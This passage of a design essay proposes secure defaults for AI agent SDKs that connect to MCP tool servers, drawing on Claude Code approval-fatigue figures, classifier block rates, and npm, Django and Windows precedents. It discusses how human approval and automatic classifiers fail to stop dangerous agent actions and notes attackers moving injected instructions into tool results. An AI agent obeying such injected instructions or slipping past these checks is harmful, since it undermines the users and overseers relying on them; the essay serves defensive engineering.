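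That increase comes mostly from missing labels, and the developer's record would avoid much of it. In the `tracker` example, if the server provided no labels, a host that relied on them would ask about all four tools, while a host that used the developer's record would ask about two.

### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many calls stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are presumably harmless, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had an outside firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary request. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate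 fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing these requests with an automatic check. Even if real users were three times as careful, most dangerous commands would get through. An SDK that asks about every call would therefore provide very little protection, even though it would look strict.

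This is a strong objection to relying mainly on approval, and a good reason to apply the other rules first. A person can't wrongly approve a call to a tool the model doesn't have, and an approved call can't delete a calendar if its token only permits reading. That should leave people with only a small number of important calls to approve.

Anthropic's data also suggest that people read a whole plan more carefully than a single command. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, though some of those rejections are surely about taste and not safety. An SDK could likewise collect the calls an agent intends to make and ask the user to approve them together. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Each booking is within budget, but anyone who saw both would notice that they come to €1,600. After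 approval, the SDK would have to run exactly the calls on the list and ask again about any others.

Software can also do the reviewing. In the same study, Anthropic's automatic check, a classifier that examines each action, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The improved version still missed 7% of the attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. But for an agent that works at night, a classifier with a firm refusal as its fallback is better than an SDK that approves everything.

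### Breaking existing programs

Thousands of programs connect to servers without any record, and all of them would stop working if an SDK suddenly required one. npm faced the same difficulty in 2026. Packages could include scripts that ran on a developer's machine during installation, and attackers had long abused them. On 9 June, GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that the next major version of npm's installer would block these scripts by default. The existing version already warned about them, and a new command listed the scripts it would block, so that developers could approve or deny each package. The installer saves their decisions in a file that the whole team shares. The new default arrived within a month, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026).

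An agent SDK could follow the same steps. One release would print a warning for every server without a record and include a command to draft the missing records. The next major version would refuse to connect to any server that still had no record. A month is probably too short for companies that run many agents, but the same steps would work over a longer period.

The drafting command shouldn't produce a record that already counts as approved, because developers tend to keep whatever a tool generates. Django, a framework for building websites, creates a secret key for each new project and writes it into the code, where anyone who can read the code can find it. *Behind the Curtain*, by Bozzolan, Calzavara and colleagues, found that the key was still fixed in the code in 41% of the Django applications studied, compared with 20% for Flask, a simpler framework that leaves developers to create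 their own key. The paper suggests that Django should leave the key out, so that the program fails until the developer runs a script to create one. Similarly, an SDK could fill in the tools that the application called during testing, but leave the approver's name blank and refuse to connect until someone enters it.

npm's change doesn't remove the need for such records. Many local MCP servers start with `npx`, and npm explains that these one-off runs have no project file in which to save an approval. And blocking installation scripts only delays a malicious server, whose main program runs a moment later when the host launches it.

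### Whether changed defaults work

Earlier software offers some evidence that a safer default protects people who would never have changed the setting themselves. A Windows feature called AutoRun could run a program from a USB stick as soon as someone plugged it in. Microsoft (2009) offered an update that switched this off for USB sticks, but for a year and a half people had to find and install it themselves. In February 2011, Microsoft began to deliver the same update automatically. The Register's *Malware abusing Windows Autorun plummets* (2011) reports that Microsoft's security software counted 1.3 million fewer infections on Windows XP and Vista in the next three months than in the three months before, though other causes may have contributed.

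Microsoft told The Register that it had waited for the industry to move to newer technology before changing AutoRun, since hardware makers relied on it to install their software. SDK maintainers have a similar reason to wait, and any resulting harm would fall on their users.

Attackers also adapt to new defences. When Microsoft started to block macros, small programs inside Office documents, criminals' use of them fell by 66% in under a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber criminals pivot away from macros as Microsoft changes bite*. But Proofpoint, the security company that collected the figures, saw criminals trying other file types. If SDKs held back changed tool descriptions, attackers would probably put more instructions into tool results, which fingerprints don't cover.

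The defaults for AutoRun and macros were set for ordinary users, whereas an SDK's defaults are set for developers, who know more and can change more. The best evidence on developers comes from Bozzolan and colleagues, who also studied protection against cross-site request forgery. In this attack, a malicious website makes a visitor's browser send a command to another site where the visitor is logged in. Django protects every page unless the developer makes an exception, while developers of Flask applications usually add the protection form by form.

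| How the application was protected | Applications | With a sensitive page left unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| On by default, switched off for some pages | 266 | 27 (10%) |
| Off by default, switched on for some pages | 122 | 48 (39%) |

The comparison isn't an experiment, and developers who choose Django may differ from those who choose Flask. But the difference is large, and the defaults plausibly contribute to it, because a developer has to think about a page to exempt it from protection but can leave one unprotected just by forgetting. Similarly, a developer who lists tools by name has to think about each one, while a wildcard can allow tools the developer never considered.

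Developer tools have been slow to adopt secure defaults before. In *Where We Stand (or Fall)*, Likaj, Khodayari and Pellegrino examined 44 popular web frameworks and found that only 11 enabled a defence against request forgery by default, although the attack was already one of the oldest on the web. They also found that framework developers and application developers often disagreed about who should deal with the remaining risks.

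### Developers who switch the defaults off

Some developers will disable any protection that gets in their way. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission requests. OpenSourceMalware's *npm v12* describes a similar problem in the editor Visual Studio Code, where attackers still spread malicious code through project tasks because many developers have turned the feature back on or other software has done it for them. OpenSourceMalware doesn't give a number, so it is hard to know how much of the benefit of turning it off has been lost.

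Other developers leave settings alone. Of the 307 Flask applications that Bozzolan and colleagues analysed, only 31 had ever overridden the default of an optional protection against stolen logins, and most of those made it stricter. The difference may be how often a protection interrupts people. Claude Code's requests came up dozens of times a day, while the login setting needed no attention after the first day. Most of the rules proposed here are more like the login setting, since a record and a list of tools take the developer a few minutes at the start and little time afterwards.

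For approvals that interrupt work, the SDK should make a narrow exception easier than a broad one. A developer who is tired of confirming `set_label` should be able to exempt that tool on that server in one line. If the only option is a mode like `bypassPermissions`, the developer will also lose the protection for `add_comment`. Django's exceptions are narrow, and each sits in the code next to the page it affects, where a colleague can question it. No SDK can stop a determined developer from writing their own connection code, so an organisation that needs a guarantee has to enforce it in the network or the sandbox.

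As the table shows, the SDK can enforce most of the requirements by default, but nearly all of them also need a decision that it can't make.

| Requirement | What the SDK does by default | Who decides or maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| No server without a record | Refuses to connect | The developer writes the record, and the organisation reviews it where it has a process for that |
| Local commands fixed in code or a reviewed file | Runs only a command that matches a record | The developer, or the user for servers on their own computer |
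| Records that the agent can't change | Checks in production whether it could write to the file | The developer or organisation sets the file permissions and the sandbox |
| Named tools instead of wildcards | Hides every other tool from the model | The developer |
| Review of new and changed tools | Withholds them | The developer, or the organisation for servers that several teams share |
| Approval for calls that write or send | Holds the call | The developer marks the tools, and the user or a rule approves the calls |
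| Isolation and narrow credentials | Starts local servers in a sandbox with only the listed variables | The developer chooses the token, and the organisation limits which tokens are available |
| Refusal when a check fails | Stops and reports the reason | The developer decides what the application does next |
| A log of decisions | Writes every entry | The organisation, or a developer working alone, keeps and reads it |
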